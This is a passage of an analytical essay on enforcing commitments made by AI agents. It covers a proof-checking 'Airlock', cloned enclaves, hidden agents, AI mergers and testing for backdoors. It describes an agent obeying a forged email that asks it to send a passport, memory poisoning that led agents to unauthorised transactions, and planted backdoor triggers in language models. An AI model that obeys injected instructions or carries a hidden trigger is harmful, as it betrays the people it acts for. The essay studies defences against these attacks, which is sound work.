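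Hotel Aurora gets a rating of 8, and the agent asks to book it for the first night at 900 EUR. This time a proof exists. The hotel can charge at most the amount in the booking, so spending can rise from 0 to at most 900 EUR, which is below 2,000. The rating is above 7, and a booking doesn't send the passport anywhere. The clauses hold whether the hotel accepts or rejects the booking, so the Airlock runs the call.

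Later the agent downloads its email and finds a message, apparently from a visa office, with instructions to send the passport to x@visa.io. The agent treats the message as genuine and tries to comply. The call would add a recipient other than the consulate to *x*.discl, so the Airlock refuses it as well. The agent cannot leak the passport through another tool either, because it never receives the file's contents and every tool that can send the file records the recipient.

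The Airlock didn't detect the commission or the fake email, and didn't need to, because it checks only what the call would do. The passport would go to the same wrong address whether that address came from a fraudster, a software bug or the agency itself. A filter for malicious instructions, by contrast, must recognise them in any wording, and the filters described earlier missed many.

Ignoring motives also has a disadvantage for the family. Their contract requires only a score of 7, so if Belvedere had scored 7, the agent could have booked it for the commission, even with a better hotel available at the same price.

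### Why not write a rule?

A simple rule could also protect the budget. If the Airlock refused any night above 600 EUR, three nights could never cost more than 1,800. But the rule would turn down Aurora at 900 EUR, even if the other two nights cost 500 each and the total came to 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their test is as permissive as a safe test can be, because any rule that uses the same information and allows only safe calls must reject every call their test rejects. An agent may still fail to find a proof that exists.

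Amazon's cloud division has taken the other approach with Greenlight, a service now in preview. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* explains that the customer writes rules, Greenlight translates them into mathematics, and the service searches the possible combinations of tool calls for one that breaks a rule. A sandbox outside the agent then enforces the rules. Because the proof is finished before the agent starts, the agent never proves anything itself, but the customer must write rules that are strict enough without blocking useful work. The proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has modelled, as Amazon acknowledges, and Proof-Carrying Contracts have the same limit.

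Another design, *Agent Contracts* (2026), ends an agent's contract automatically when the agent violates it. That is reasonable for a computing-time budget, where a small overrun does little harm. It would not help with the passport, which nobody can take back once the agent has sent it.

### The statement that a proof must establish

In the paper's notation, *s* is a state of everything relevant to the contract, and C(*s*) means that the clauses hold in that state. The agent sees only part of the state, View(*s*). Each tool comes with a model, D, of its possible effects. D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that calling the tool with input *i* in state *s* might lead to state *s*′ at some moment before the call ends. The model must also allow for changes that other people cause during the call, such as new mail arriving.

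For an agent that sees *v* and wants its call to run immediately, the statement to prove is:

for every active state *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*): there is an *s*′ with D(*i*, *s*, *s*′), and C(*s*′) holds for every such *s*′.

("Active" means that the contract has started and not yet closed.) The agent has to consider every state compatible with what it can see, because any of them might be the real one. In each state, the model must allow at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows must satisfy the clauses. Without the requirement of at least one outcome, a call that the model didn't describe at all would pass, because it would have no outcomes that could violate the clauses.

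Prices or bookings can change while the agent is writing a proof, so the Airlock keeps running its own routine, called control, which can wait, correct a problem or close the contract. A request includes the number of control steps its proof allows for, and the request lapses if the Airlock has taken more.

The paper's example of control is an agent that runs jobs on rented computers within a budget *B*. If *b* is the bill so far, *r* the highest rate at which the jobs can charge, and *h* the time needed to shut them down, the clause is

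*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*.

If the budget is 100 EUR and the jobs cost 12 EUR an hour and take 15 minutes to shut down, the Airlock must keep 3 EUR in reserve to cover what they cost during the shutdown. Control therefore has to start the shutdown before the bill passes 97 EUR. The agent can't start new jobs that would use up the reserve, because it could not prove that the clause would still hold.

### What the theorems guarantee

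The first theorem is about the Airlock's records. Whatever requests and proofs the agent sends, the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, including while a call is still running. If *s*(τ) is the state at time τ, then

C(*s*(τ)) for every τ from start to close.

The proof goes step by step, much like David and colleagues' proof for their monitor. Control can start the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses. Every later step is either another control step, which the designers have shown in advance to be safe, or a call with a correct proof. Every state that an operation starts in or passes through therefore satisfies the clauses.

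The second theorem is that a contract of the standard form ends in exactly one of three ways: it never starts because its conditions weren't met, the Airlock settles it, or the Airlock terminates it. The Airlock settles only if Goal(*s*(τ)) holds when settlement begins. In the session, the agent tries to collect the 300 EUR while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock refuses. Once the visa arrives, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family, so the family can't withhold a fee the agency has earned.

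A third theorem extends the guarantee from the records to the world. Let *w*(τ) be the actual state of the world and Safe(*w*) the protection that the parties want, for example that the family is never charged more than 2,000 EUR. Under further assumptions,

Safe(*w*(τ)) for every τ from start to close.

A later theorem combines these results and shows that they hold for every agent. It adds that if a contract with a deadline has started, settlement or termination begins by the deadline. The Airlock can guarantee this because it holds the escrow and can send the refund itself, whereas a monitor that can only refuse actions could not. The theorem guarantees only that the refund begins, so a bank could still delay it. It also assumes that nobody stops the Airlock for long. If a host shut it down on day 29, the 300 EUR would be stuck, much as A could freeze B's money by stopping P.

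### What has to be true for the theorems to apply

Ciliberto and colleagues list seven assumptions, and none of them requires the agent to be honest or competent.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that a call can reach | The model of the booking tool leaves out a fee |
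| Control | The contract starts within its clauses and control keeps it there | Control waits past the deadline |
| Execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call that it checked | An error changes 900 to 9,000 after the check |
| Fidelity | The records go on describing the world correctly | A hotel charges more than the recorded limit |
| Adequacy | The clauses are enough to secure what the parties want | The contract forgets to name a city |
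| Isolation | The agent affects nothing except through its approved calls | The agent has its own login to the hotel's website |

Three of these can be written briefly. Let E be what a tool can really do to the state, as opposed to its model D, and let ρ(*w*, *s*) mean that the records in *s* describe the world *w* correctly. For every call that the model permits:

- Coverage: if E(*i*, *s*, *s*′), then D(*i*, *s*, *s*′).
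- Fidelity: if ρ(*w*, *s*) holds when the call begins, and the call can lead to *w*′ and *s*′, then ρ(*w*′, *s*′).
- Adequacy: if ρ(*w*, *s*) and C(*s*), then Safe(*w*).

The guarantee can be invalid if a model leaves out an outcome that does happen, but including outcomes that never happen only makes proofs harder to find.

The paper shows how to establish fidelity for payments. To pay a hotel up to 900 EUR, the Airlock first enters the payment and its limit in a ledger. Only then does it ask the payment provider for something like a single-use card with the same limit. For payment *j*, let *r*ⱼ be the amount in the ledger, *u*ⱼ the limit on the card, and *a*ⱼ the amount actually charged. Then

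*a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ.

Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged never exceeds the ledger total, which the clauses keep at or below 2,000 EUR. The Airlock must enter each payment before its receipt arrives. Otherwise, a card that a hotel had not yet charged would be missing from the total, and the agent could spend the same money twice. Because the Airlock never deletes an entry, the limit also holds for charges that arrive after the contract has closed.

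That argument depends partly on the Airlock's code, which somebody can verify, and partly on the provider refusing any charge above a card's limit. Bookings depend even more on other people. A genuine confirmation proves that the booking service sent it, but the hotel might still cancel. Even if every assumption holds, the second theorem covers only the moment when settlement begins. A hotel that promised to hold the room until then could cancel the next day, and the agency would keep its 300 EUR.

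The checker is probably the least worrying item in the table. Lean has had bugs, but as Hindustan Times notes, programmers have written its core in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug. An Airlock could require all of them to accept a proof, and Ciliberto and colleagues point out that only one would then need to be sound.

### Why the agent has to be confined

Listing every route, as described earlier, is easiest for the agent itself because its developers can choose what it connects to. In this design, the agent runs in a container or a small virtual machine. It has no access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords, and no network connection except to the company that runs its language model, if the contract allows this.

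An appendix to the paper describes what would happen without this confinement. Suppose the travel agent also had its own access to the payment account and used it to spend 2,500 EUR while the Airlock was running another operation. The theorems would no longer apply, and the reason would depend on the records.

If the records didn't change, they would still show spending within the budget but would no longer describe the world, so fidelity would fail. If the records did change to include the payment, the model of the operation under way at the time would probably not have included that change, so coverage would fail.

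If the designers tried to repair coverage by adding such payments to every model, every call would have a possible outcome that broke the budget. No call could then have a proof, so the agent could do nothing. Control would fail for the same reason. If they instead defined the records so that direct payments didn't count, records that satisfied every clause could describe a family that had overspent, and adequacy would fail.

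With the agent confined, the problem disappears. Write *E*ᵅ for the possible effects of a tool while agent α is present, and *E*• for its possible effects with none of the agent's processes running and everybody else carrying on as usual. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that under isolation

*E*ᵅ(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⟹ *E*•(*i*, *s*, *s*′).

Anything that can happen during a tool call with the agent present could also happen without the agent. Engineers can therefore study each tool once, with no agent running, and apply the results to any agent, including one that an attacker has hijacked.

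With the Airlock, the family has to find out whether anything can leave the sandbox except through the five tools in the contract, and what each tool can do. These questions are still difficult, but engineers can answer them by examining a particular piece of software, and the answers don't depend on which agent the agency chooses. Without the Airlock, the family would have to find out whether the agent will resist a commission or see through a fake email, which nobody can reliably determine for a language model.

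If another company runs the language model, that company receives everything the agent reads, however strictly the Airlock checks the agent's calls. The parties to a contract about secrets therefore have to name that company as a permitted recipient, run the model themselves, or run it inside a TEE. Under the travel contract, the agent never sees the passport, so the company doesn't receive it either.

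### Can anybody break such a commitment?

The subtitle of Ciliberto and colleagues' paper, *Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break*, fairly describes what they prove about agents if the assumptions hold. The family can be disappointed even if the agent keeps its commitments.

First, the clauses may be wrong. The travel contract, as printed, requires a booking for each of three nights but doesn't name a city. An agent could book three well-rated hotels in three countries and collect its fee once the visa came through. A real contract would presumably name the city, but other omissions are harder to spot. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a similar contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. They suggest that the parties reuse templates that others have reviewed and get help from "formalizer" agents, which would draft clauses, explain them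 in ordinary language and look for absurd results that the clauses permit. The family would then see the three-country trip before signing. This seems useful, but the formalizer would be another language model that could miss something, and the paper leaves testing the idea to later work.

A tool's model can also be wrong. Suppose the payment provider lets hotels charge 5 percent more than a card's limit. The ledger could show 2,000 EUR while the family paid 2,100, and every proof would still be correct. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend entering the limit plus the tolerance in the ledger. For assumptions that nobody can fully verify, they recommend that the parties write down before signing who is responsible for each one, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. For example, the provider might promise to enforce its limits, with a refund from reserved funds if a comparison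 with its statements showed an overcharge. They say that compensation deals with the consequences of a failure but doesn't prevent it.

The expert model is another weak point, because the contract treats its rating as true. Belvedere's owners could tailor a description to the model and get an 8 for a poor hotel. Keeping the first rating on record helps only while the evidence stays the same, so new photographs might give the hotel another chance. The paper advises the parties to test an expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, specify what evidence it receives, limit repeated attempts, and agree when new evidence justifies a new rating. These sensible precautions make mistakes less likely but don't rule them out. The theorem guarantees only that every hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, not that the hotel is good.

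Finally, the principal can act outside the Airlock. If A's purchasing agent ran inside an Airlock, with a clause limiting payments from the joint fund to listed suppliers, it couldn't reach the browser with the saved bank login. But the finance director could still log in from a phone, because the Airlock isolates only the agent's processes.

Ciliberto and colleagues deal with this through custody. For the fund, that means the sole control described earlier, where the Airlock holds the only key the bank accepts. If the bank won't agree to that, the Airlock protects B from A's agent but not from A.

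Custody also has to begin before anyone can keep a copy outside the Airlock. If the travel agency kept a scan of the family's passport from an earlier trip, one of its employees could email the scan to anyone, and the Airlock's records would still show the consulate as the only recipient. The family would have to either settle for a narrower promise, that the Airlock's copy goes only to the consulate, or accept the risk from the older copy.

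The choice of host also matters, because people with physical access to current chips have forged attestation reports. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that anyone may host an Airlock because the parties check what runs and not who runs it. Their paper also describes an Airlock operated by a third party that both sides trust, which would be a better choice for the family than a server in the agency's office.

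### Proofs in Lean, and work still to do

The researchers have published their definitions and theorems in Lean, with machine-checked proofs. Lean can confirm that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but showing that a particular sandbox has no leaks, or that a particular hotel keeps its bookings, requires evidence about that sandbox or hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues cite earlier research which found that failures in formally verified systems often came from mistaken specifications or unverified parts.

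They also report no experiments, so it isn't known how often an agent would find its proofs in time or what resources that would take. Existing tools can easily prove simple arithmetic, such as 900 ≤ 2000, but harder clauses could need long searches, and no general method can decide every statement that a contract might require. An agent that can't find a proof does no harm, but the family doesn't get its holiday. The researchers propose measuring completed tasks as well as violations, so that an Airlock that refused everything wouldn't count as a success.

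The theorems also cover only one agent working under one contract. If the family hired two agencies under two contracts like this one, each Airlock would enforce its own limit of 2,000 EUR, and the family could pay 4,000 EUR without either contract being broken. Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources, and agents that hire other agents, to a second paper.

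## Checking whether an unattested copy can act

A could exceed a spending limit by running two copies of the same program, much as two Airlocks could together exceed the family's budget. Anyone who has a program's files can copy them without changing the original, so B cannot tell from a report about one instance whether another exists.

A could have an extra agent in any of three ways:

- A runs P twice. Both instances are genuine, and each can produce a valid report.
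- A stops P and restarts it from an old saved file, so that P has no record of what it did since.
- A runs something outside any TEE, such as a version of P without the payee check, or a different agent altogether.

Hardware and external record-keeping can deal with duplicates and old files, though with drawbacks. Nobody knows how to prove that A has no agent outside a TEE.

### Two instances of an honest program

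Whether running P twice is harmless depends on the promise, even though both instances follow the same rules. Suppose the firms add a rule that P may sign payments totaling at most 500 a day, and P keeps a running total. If A runs two instances, each starts the day at zero and signs 500. The fund pays out 1,000, although neither instance has broken its rule. With *k* instances and a limit of *M* for each, the total can reach *kM*.

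Running several instances of P doesn't break the promise about suppliers if the list is in P's source code. Every instance checks each payee against the same list, so none will approve an unlisted account. The same is generally true of any rule that P can apply to one payment by itself, but duplicates can break a rule that depends on P's memory of other payments, such as a spending limit or a promise to pay each invoice only once.

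*No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) studies duplicates in SGX, an Intel TEE that isolates a single application instead of a whole virtual machine. SGX prevents anyone from copying the application's memory while it runs, but the operator can start as many instances of the application as the machine has room for. Intel acknowledges that nothing distinguishes these instances, because they all have the same measurement.

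This matters most for secrets that an application saves. To keep data across a restart, an SGX application seals it, which means encrypting it with a key that depends on the machine and the application's identity. Every instance of the same application on the same machine can open the sealed file, but other machines cannot. If P sealed its payment key to preserve it through a power cut, a second instance of P could open the file and sign payments that the bank would accept.

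An application can also seal data to its developer's identity, which lets any program from that developer open the data on that machine. If P sealed its key this way, A could write a program without the payee check and use the key to pay anybody. B should check P's source for this.

The simplest remedy for the joint fund is for P never to save its key, as described earlier, but payments would then stop after every restart until the two firms registered a new key.

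### Old files and counters

Suppose P does save its records. P signs 500 in the morning and saves the new total. A stops P, restores last night's file, which has a total of zero, and restarts P. P signs another 500. The sealed file is genuine, but P cannot tell from the seal whether it is the latest one. If P kept the supplier list in the file, A could also restore a supplier the firms had removed.

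The standard remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in the hardware that can only go up. Each time P saves, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the file. After a restart, P rejects any file whose value is lower than the counter's.

Counters do not prevent duplication. If two instances start from the latest file before either saves again, both find that the file matches the counter. Let *s*₀ be the saved state and F(*s*, *i*) the state that follows when P receives input *i*. If the instances receive different inputs, they move to

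F(*s*₀, *i*₁) and F(*s*₀, *i*₂).

Each of these is a proper successor of *s*₀, but neither includes what the other instance did. This happens only if the instances run at the same time, as Briongos and Soriente point out. A second instance that starts after the first has saved will load the newer file and continue correctly.

Briongos and Soriente examined 72 proposed SGX applications and judged 14 of them vulnerable to duplication, including three that used counters. One of the three was BI-SGX. Earlier researchers had found that an operator could restore its old states and had suggested adding counters, but Briongos and Soriente showed that duplication still worked against the repaired version. Seven of the 14 never saved anything, so an operator had no old file to restore but could still run several instances and send each user to a different one.

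*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis and sorted the failures into three kinds. With some databases, one user may never see another's changes because the two have reached different instances. Applications that save their state can end up with several valid files, and the operator chooses which one to restore. Services that hide who sent a request become less private because each instance mixes fewer people's requests. Databases did worst, with nine of the 14 surveyed vulnerable.

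The survey covers only SGX, whereas many newer services run in protected virtual machines. The researchers also left out projects without documentation and assessed most applications by reading papers and code. Still, the designers of these applications were specialists who had thought about dishonest operators, and a fifth of them missed this problem or left it open.

### Who keeps the register

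Briongos and colleagues say that hardware counters are not available for SGX in the cloud, so a cloud customer needs outside help even to guard against the reuse of old files. One system, ROTE, uses a group of TEE programs on different machines to track the latest states of other applications. But somebody could duplicate the group while its owner is setting it up. ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this, and a later system, Narrator, relies on a blockchain. Briongos and colleagues consider such trusted parties hard to find in practice.

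The joint fund already has one. If the bank enforces the daily limit, all instances of P draw on the same 500, no matter how many there are or which file each started from. B would have to ask for this specifically, because a bank that only checks signatures would accept both instances' payments if they shared a key.

An application can sometimes protect itself without a register. Proof of Luck, a blockchain design in the survey, reserves every counter on the machine when it starts, so a second instance cannot start. This also prevents other applications on the machine from using counters.

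Briongos and Soriente's own solution, CloneBuster, uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory shared by programs on the same machine. Each instance fills a particular part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly times how long the data takes to read. A second instance would use the same part of the cache and push out the first instance's data, making the reads slower. In tests, CloneBuster detected clones with an F1 score of up to 0.999 and slowed applications by at most 4 percent. It adds about 800 lines of code. Briongos and Soriente argue that it works even if the operating system is malicious.

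CloneBuster finds only instances of the same program on the same machine. It misses a program that differs by one character, which uses another part of the cache, and a copy on a second machine, which has its own cache. Neither could open a file that P had sealed to P's measurement, so the limitation is acceptable for protecting saved secrets. But CloneBuster does not help B find A's other agents.

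### An agent outside every TEE

Program equilibrium works only if the program a player shows is the one that acts. In a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, a forum post about trust between AI agents, a reader called Nisan suggests that trusted execution environments (TEEs), verified start-up and audits of chip factories could together prove this about an AI. Even with that proof, A could still have another agent that never speaks to B.

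That agent doesn't have to be a copy of P, so B would learn little by searching A's computers for files that resemble P. B would have to rule out every program that can pay. There have been several attempts to prove something like this about computers, but each guarantees something narrower.

### Overwriting a memory

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) explains that someone might want proof that a small device has erased its memory before installing new software on it or passing it to a new owner. The paper cites an argument by Perito and Tsudik that erasure is a form of attestation, since a device that has overwritten its whole memory cannot still contain malware.

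A simple version of the proof works as follows. Suppose a sensor has one megabyte of memory that it can write to.

1. The verifier sends the sensor one megabyte of random data.
2. The sensor stores the data, which takes up all its memory. Random data cannot be compressed, so no room remains for the old program.
3. The sensor returns a value that it can compute only if it still has all the data.

The verifier must know exactly how much memory the sensor has. The sensor must also have no helper, or it could keep its old program and send the data to the helper, which would work out the answer. Some protocols time the replies, so that a distant helper would answer too late.

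B could use a proof like this to check that a server is clean before A installs P on it. But a server can have extra disks attached, so its total memory is much harder to establish than a sensor's. A could also copy the old program to another computer before the erasure and put it back afterwards. The proof would not rule this out, because it only shows that one memory held nothing but random data at one moment.

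### Deleting something that nobody can copy

Nobody can prove that they have deleted ordinary data, because they could have kept a backup. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) gives a way to prove deletion for data encrypted in quantum states. Broadbent and Islam compare this to returning a locked safe. If Bob returns the safe without ever having had the key, he can't read the contents even if he gets the key later. Bob could copy ordinary encrypted data before returning it, but nobody can, in general, copy an unknown quantum state. He can therefore make a measurement that destroys his chance of reading the message, and use the result as a certificate of deletion.

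The scheme is feasible with current equipment because honest users only need to prepare and measure single quantum bits. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) suggests using the idea for data that a customer stores on a quantum cloud server and later wants deleted. It also develops versions with public keys and ordinary communication, whereas the original scheme required the sender to transmit quantum states.

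None of this helps with a language model that A already has. Its weights are ordinary numbers, and any existing copies would remain even if A later encoded the weights in quantum states.

Certified deletion is suitable for data that the holder stores without ever reading, because the guarantee applies only to someone who has never had the encrypted data and the key together. It would not work for a new model that B supplies in encrypted form for A to run. A's computer would have to decrypt the model to run it, and from then on A could keep an ordinary copy.

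### Counting the machines

A program needs a computer to run on, so B might try to account for A's computers instead. Suppose A is a large firm and gives B a list of 1,000 machines. Ten of them contain a hidden agent. B chooses 50 at random, inspects them, and is skilled enough to recognise the agent wherever it is present. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* machines from *n*. The chance that B finds at least one of the ten is

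1 − C(990, 50) / C(1000, 50) ≈ 0.40.

B would have to inspect 258 machines to raise this to 95 percent. But A needs only one hidden agent, which is much harder to find than ten.

| Where the agent is | B inspects 50 | B inspects 258 | B inspects all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On ten listed machines | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| On one listed machine | 5% | 26% | 100% |
| On a machine missing from the list | 0% | 0% | 0% |

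Even the 100 percent figures assume that B inspects every machine at the same moment. If B inspected 50 a day, inspecting them all would take 20 days, and A could move the agent to machines B had already checked.

The last row is the serious problem. Nuclear inspectors face it when they check whether a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. A declaration is correct if the nuclear material it lists is in the stated places and amounts, and complete if the country has no other material that it should have declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq accepted inspections of its declared material while it ran a secret weapons programme. In countries that accept the stronger rules introduced since then, inspectors can also visit undeclared places and take environmental samples.

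Those samples are useful because enriching uranium tends to leave traces outside the building, whereas copying a file onto a laptop leaves nothing comparable for an inspector to collect.

Some researchers hope to use TEEs to verify international agreements on AI. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) proposes starting from products that companies already want to sell. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have designed AI services that run in TEEs, so that even the operator shouldn't be able to read users' messages. A user's app checks the attestation before sending anything, and an auditor would need to make a similar check. The attested software could also pass every request through safety filters and log it, without anyone having to read private conversations.

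This plan is attractive for the machines that take part, because ordinary customers would pay for much of the verification. But an app checks only the machine it connects to, and no customer's app connects to a secret one. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem with TEEs, but even if chips were perfectly auditable, auditing them would not show how many other chips exist.

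Hardware accounting is more promising for the largest AI systems than for the joint fund, because a program that sends one instruction to a bank can run on a laptop. Running a frontier model typically takes several specialised chips, and training one takes far more, so a secret project would have to obtain and power a lot of equipment.

Physical limits can also slow copying. Gloria Z notes that a network cable can carry only so much data per second, even if somebody has broken the security rules. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. If the only connection out of a building carried 1,000 bytes a second, sending the model out would take about 185 days, much longer than the fund's 30 days.

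That would protect a secret model well, provided no copy existed outside at the start and nobody carried one out on a disk. It would not help with a model that anyone can download, such as the one Bodea and colleagues used to test Omega.

### Building a successor together

B can instead assume that A has as many agents as it likes and make sure that none of them has anything to act with. Giving P the only key that the bank accepts does this for one account. A much older proposal would do it for everything an AI system owns.

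In a message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies in the same position. They can trade, which means bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each knows things that the other doesn't. Or they can merge. A merged company has to make sure that its managers and staff act in its interest, which costs money for as long as it exists. Dai thought that AIs could avoid this by building a third AI with a goal they had agreed on, and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. If U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves each of the originals, the new AI would try to maximise

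*w*U₁ + (1 − *w*)U₂,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that they settle by bargaining.

Each AI would have to verify the successor only once, while the AIs were building it. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what an existing AI is running. For this reason, he suggested that any society of AIs might merge into one.

The idea of a merger and the method of proving it are often mentioned together but have different origins. Tim Freeman proposed the method as a way for one AI to prove its source code to another. Both AIs would monitor the construction of a new version of the first AI and see which code went into it. The old version would then hand over its resources to the new one and shut down. For a merger in Dai's sense, both AIs would hand over their resources to one new machine. Participants in these discussions later called this secure joint construction and acknowledged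 that they were assuming the technology for it.

One of the AIs may have to transfer its assets first, and the other could then refuse to transfer its own. The successor's program can remove this risk. If only B's assets arrive, the successor acts as B would have acted alone, and it pursues the joint plan only after both AIs have transferred their assets. B then loses nothing by going first. Similarly, the joint fund's program could return B's 5,000 if A's 5,000 had not arrived by day 3.

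The old AIs are supposed to shut down at the end, but nobody could verify this because either might have a copy elsewhere. Freeman's method addresses this by transferring the old AIs' resources away from them. A surviving copy without money, computers or authority can do little harm, so the method depends on the transfer being complete.

### Whether the transfer is complete

B can check whether everything A promised to transfer has arrived. Checking whether A had other assets, or can still use the ones it handed over, is much harder. What B can establish depends on the kind of asset.

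| Asset | Who can confirm that the successor has it | Could A still use it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Money in a bank account | The bank | No, if the bank ends A's access |
| Land | The land registry | No, once the registry names the successor as owner |
| Computers | Anyone who watches the delivery | Only if A left a way to log in |
| Cryptocurrency | Anyone who reads the blockchain | No, if A pays it to a key that the successor made |
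| Model weights, data and secrets | The successor | Yes, because A can keep a copy |
| Assets that A never mentioned | Nobody | Yes |

Dai wanted the AIs to transfer all their information as well as their physical assets. But giving information to the successor doesn't remove it from A. A long list of confirmed transfers also doesn't show that the list is complete, just as finding 1,000 clean computers doesn't show that there isn't another computer.

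A would often have a reason to hold something back. Suppose each side owns 100, pooling multiplies the value of whatever the successor receives by *g*, and the successor divides the result equally. If A secretly keeps *h* for itself, A ends up with

*g*(200 − *h*)/2 + *h* = 100*g* + *h*(1 − *g*/2).

So A gains by hiding assets whenever *g* is less than 2. In the joint fund, each firm's 5,000 becomes 6,000, so *g* is 1.2. At that rate, honest parties would get 120 each. If A hid 20, it would end up with 128 and B with 108.

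The parties could instruct the successor to punish concealment, for example by working for B alone if it discovered hidden assets. A would then be left with only the 20 it had hidden, which is 100 less than it would have had by being honest. A would be risking 100 to gain 8, so hiding the assets would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were below about 7 percent. B could rely on this threat if the hidden asset were a building or a large bank balance, but a spare copy of some software is probably much less likely to be discovered.

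According to *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it seemingly cannot merge with one that doesn't, or that allows it in a different way. If A's staff alone could change the merged successor, they would control B's assets as well as A's. So the two sides would have to share that power or give it up.

Today's agents also differ from the AIs in these proposals, which own their assets and shut down after handing them over. Firm A owns the assets its agent uses, and it will still be in business on day 31, with its staff, other accounts and any other agents it runs.

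B doesn't need a merger, because the promise covers only the money in the fund. Only the 10,000 has to be transferred completely. The bank can confirm that the money has arrived and that nobody at A can order a payment. A can keep all its other assets and any number of agents, as long as the promise isn't extended to cover what they do.

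## Checking whether a later input could cause defection

Once only P can order payments from the fund, B's money depends on what P does, rather than on what A's other agents do. P's code stays the same for 30 days, but its action also depends on its memory *m* and its next input *i*, so we can write the action as P(*m*, *i*). The measurement identifies P but does not limit *m* or *i*.

This makes little difference for the P described so far, because P compares every payee with a fixed list. But suppose suppliers often change banks, and A wants P to pay their new accounts without asking B each time. A gives P a language model that reads suppliers' emails and decides whether a new account belongs to a listed supplier. Call the original P the list version and the new one the model version. Both can produce valid attestation reports, but an email can redirect money only in the model version.

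A bad entry in the agent's memory can have the same effect. Allen and colleagues describe attacks on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that manage cryptocurrency, in which small changes to the stored context led agents to make unauthorised transactions. A TEE can stop the machine's operator from editing that memory and restrict the agent to approved sources. But it is poorly suited to detecting whether a new message from an approved source is malicious.

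### Agreed conditions and triggers

B wants P's behaviour to change in some circumstances. The firms might agree that P returns B's money if A's 5,000 has not arrived by day 3, or that A may use whatever is left as it likes after day 30. A trigger has the same form, "if this happens, do that", and the only difference is that the parties never agreed to it. B therefore has to compare each condition in P with the agreement.

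An agreed condition can also do harm if its input is false. If P reads the date from A's server, A could set the clock to day 31 on day 12 and then spend the money as if the commitment had expired. A price can be false too. Suppose P may use an emergency supplier when paper costs more than 50 a box, and checks the price on a website. Allen and colleagues point out that cryptographic tools can prove which website a figure came from, but not that the figure is right.

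Some triggers are accidental. Even if A built the model version in good faith, a fraudster's email may still make it defect. Other triggers are backdoors, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as instructions, learned in training, to do what the attacker chose when a certain phrase appears.

*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by a topic, a writing style or a grammatical pattern, and others that need several separate phrases at once, which makes accidental activation much rarer. In the joint fund, the trigger could be an invoice number or an unusually formal apology for late delivery. A could plant a backdoor, have a friend send the triggering email on day 12, and blame the model. B would find it hard to prove that A did this deliberately.

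### What 10,000 clean tests establish

B could send the model version 10,000 test emails and check where it pays. Suppose it never pays an unlisted account. Let *p* be the chance that it defects on one email, and assume that the test emails are independent random draws from the same mixture that P will receive later. The chance of 10,000 clean results is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

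(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

If P later handles 5,000 emails and defects at that rate, the chance of at least one defection is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78.

The tests have not ruled out a rate high enough that P would probably break the promise, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. More tests help, but B needs a great many.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate per email | Chance of a defection in 5,000 emails at that rate |
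|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 78% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1.5% |

These figures become useless if somebody chooses the inputs. Suppose A has planted a trigger that is one particular eight-digit invoice number. A random test has a 1 in 100 million chance of containing it, so a set of 10,000 tests has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The bound of 3 in 10,000 would be correct for random invoices, but A would send the invoice with the trigger number.

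*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds it accurate. The company then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves the loan.

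B can also hire people to attack P with known scams. They will probably find more accidental triggers than testing with random emails would, but their attempts aren't a random sample either, so finding no triggers gives B no bound on the rate.

### Rice's theorem, and what it leaves possible

Since B has P's source code, it could try to analyse the program instead. But by Rice's theorem, if a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

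No algorithm can always determine whether a program would ever pay an unlisted account. If an algorithm D could, then for any program Q that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, pays an unlisted account. The new program defects exactly when Q finishes, so we could use D to determine whether any such Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

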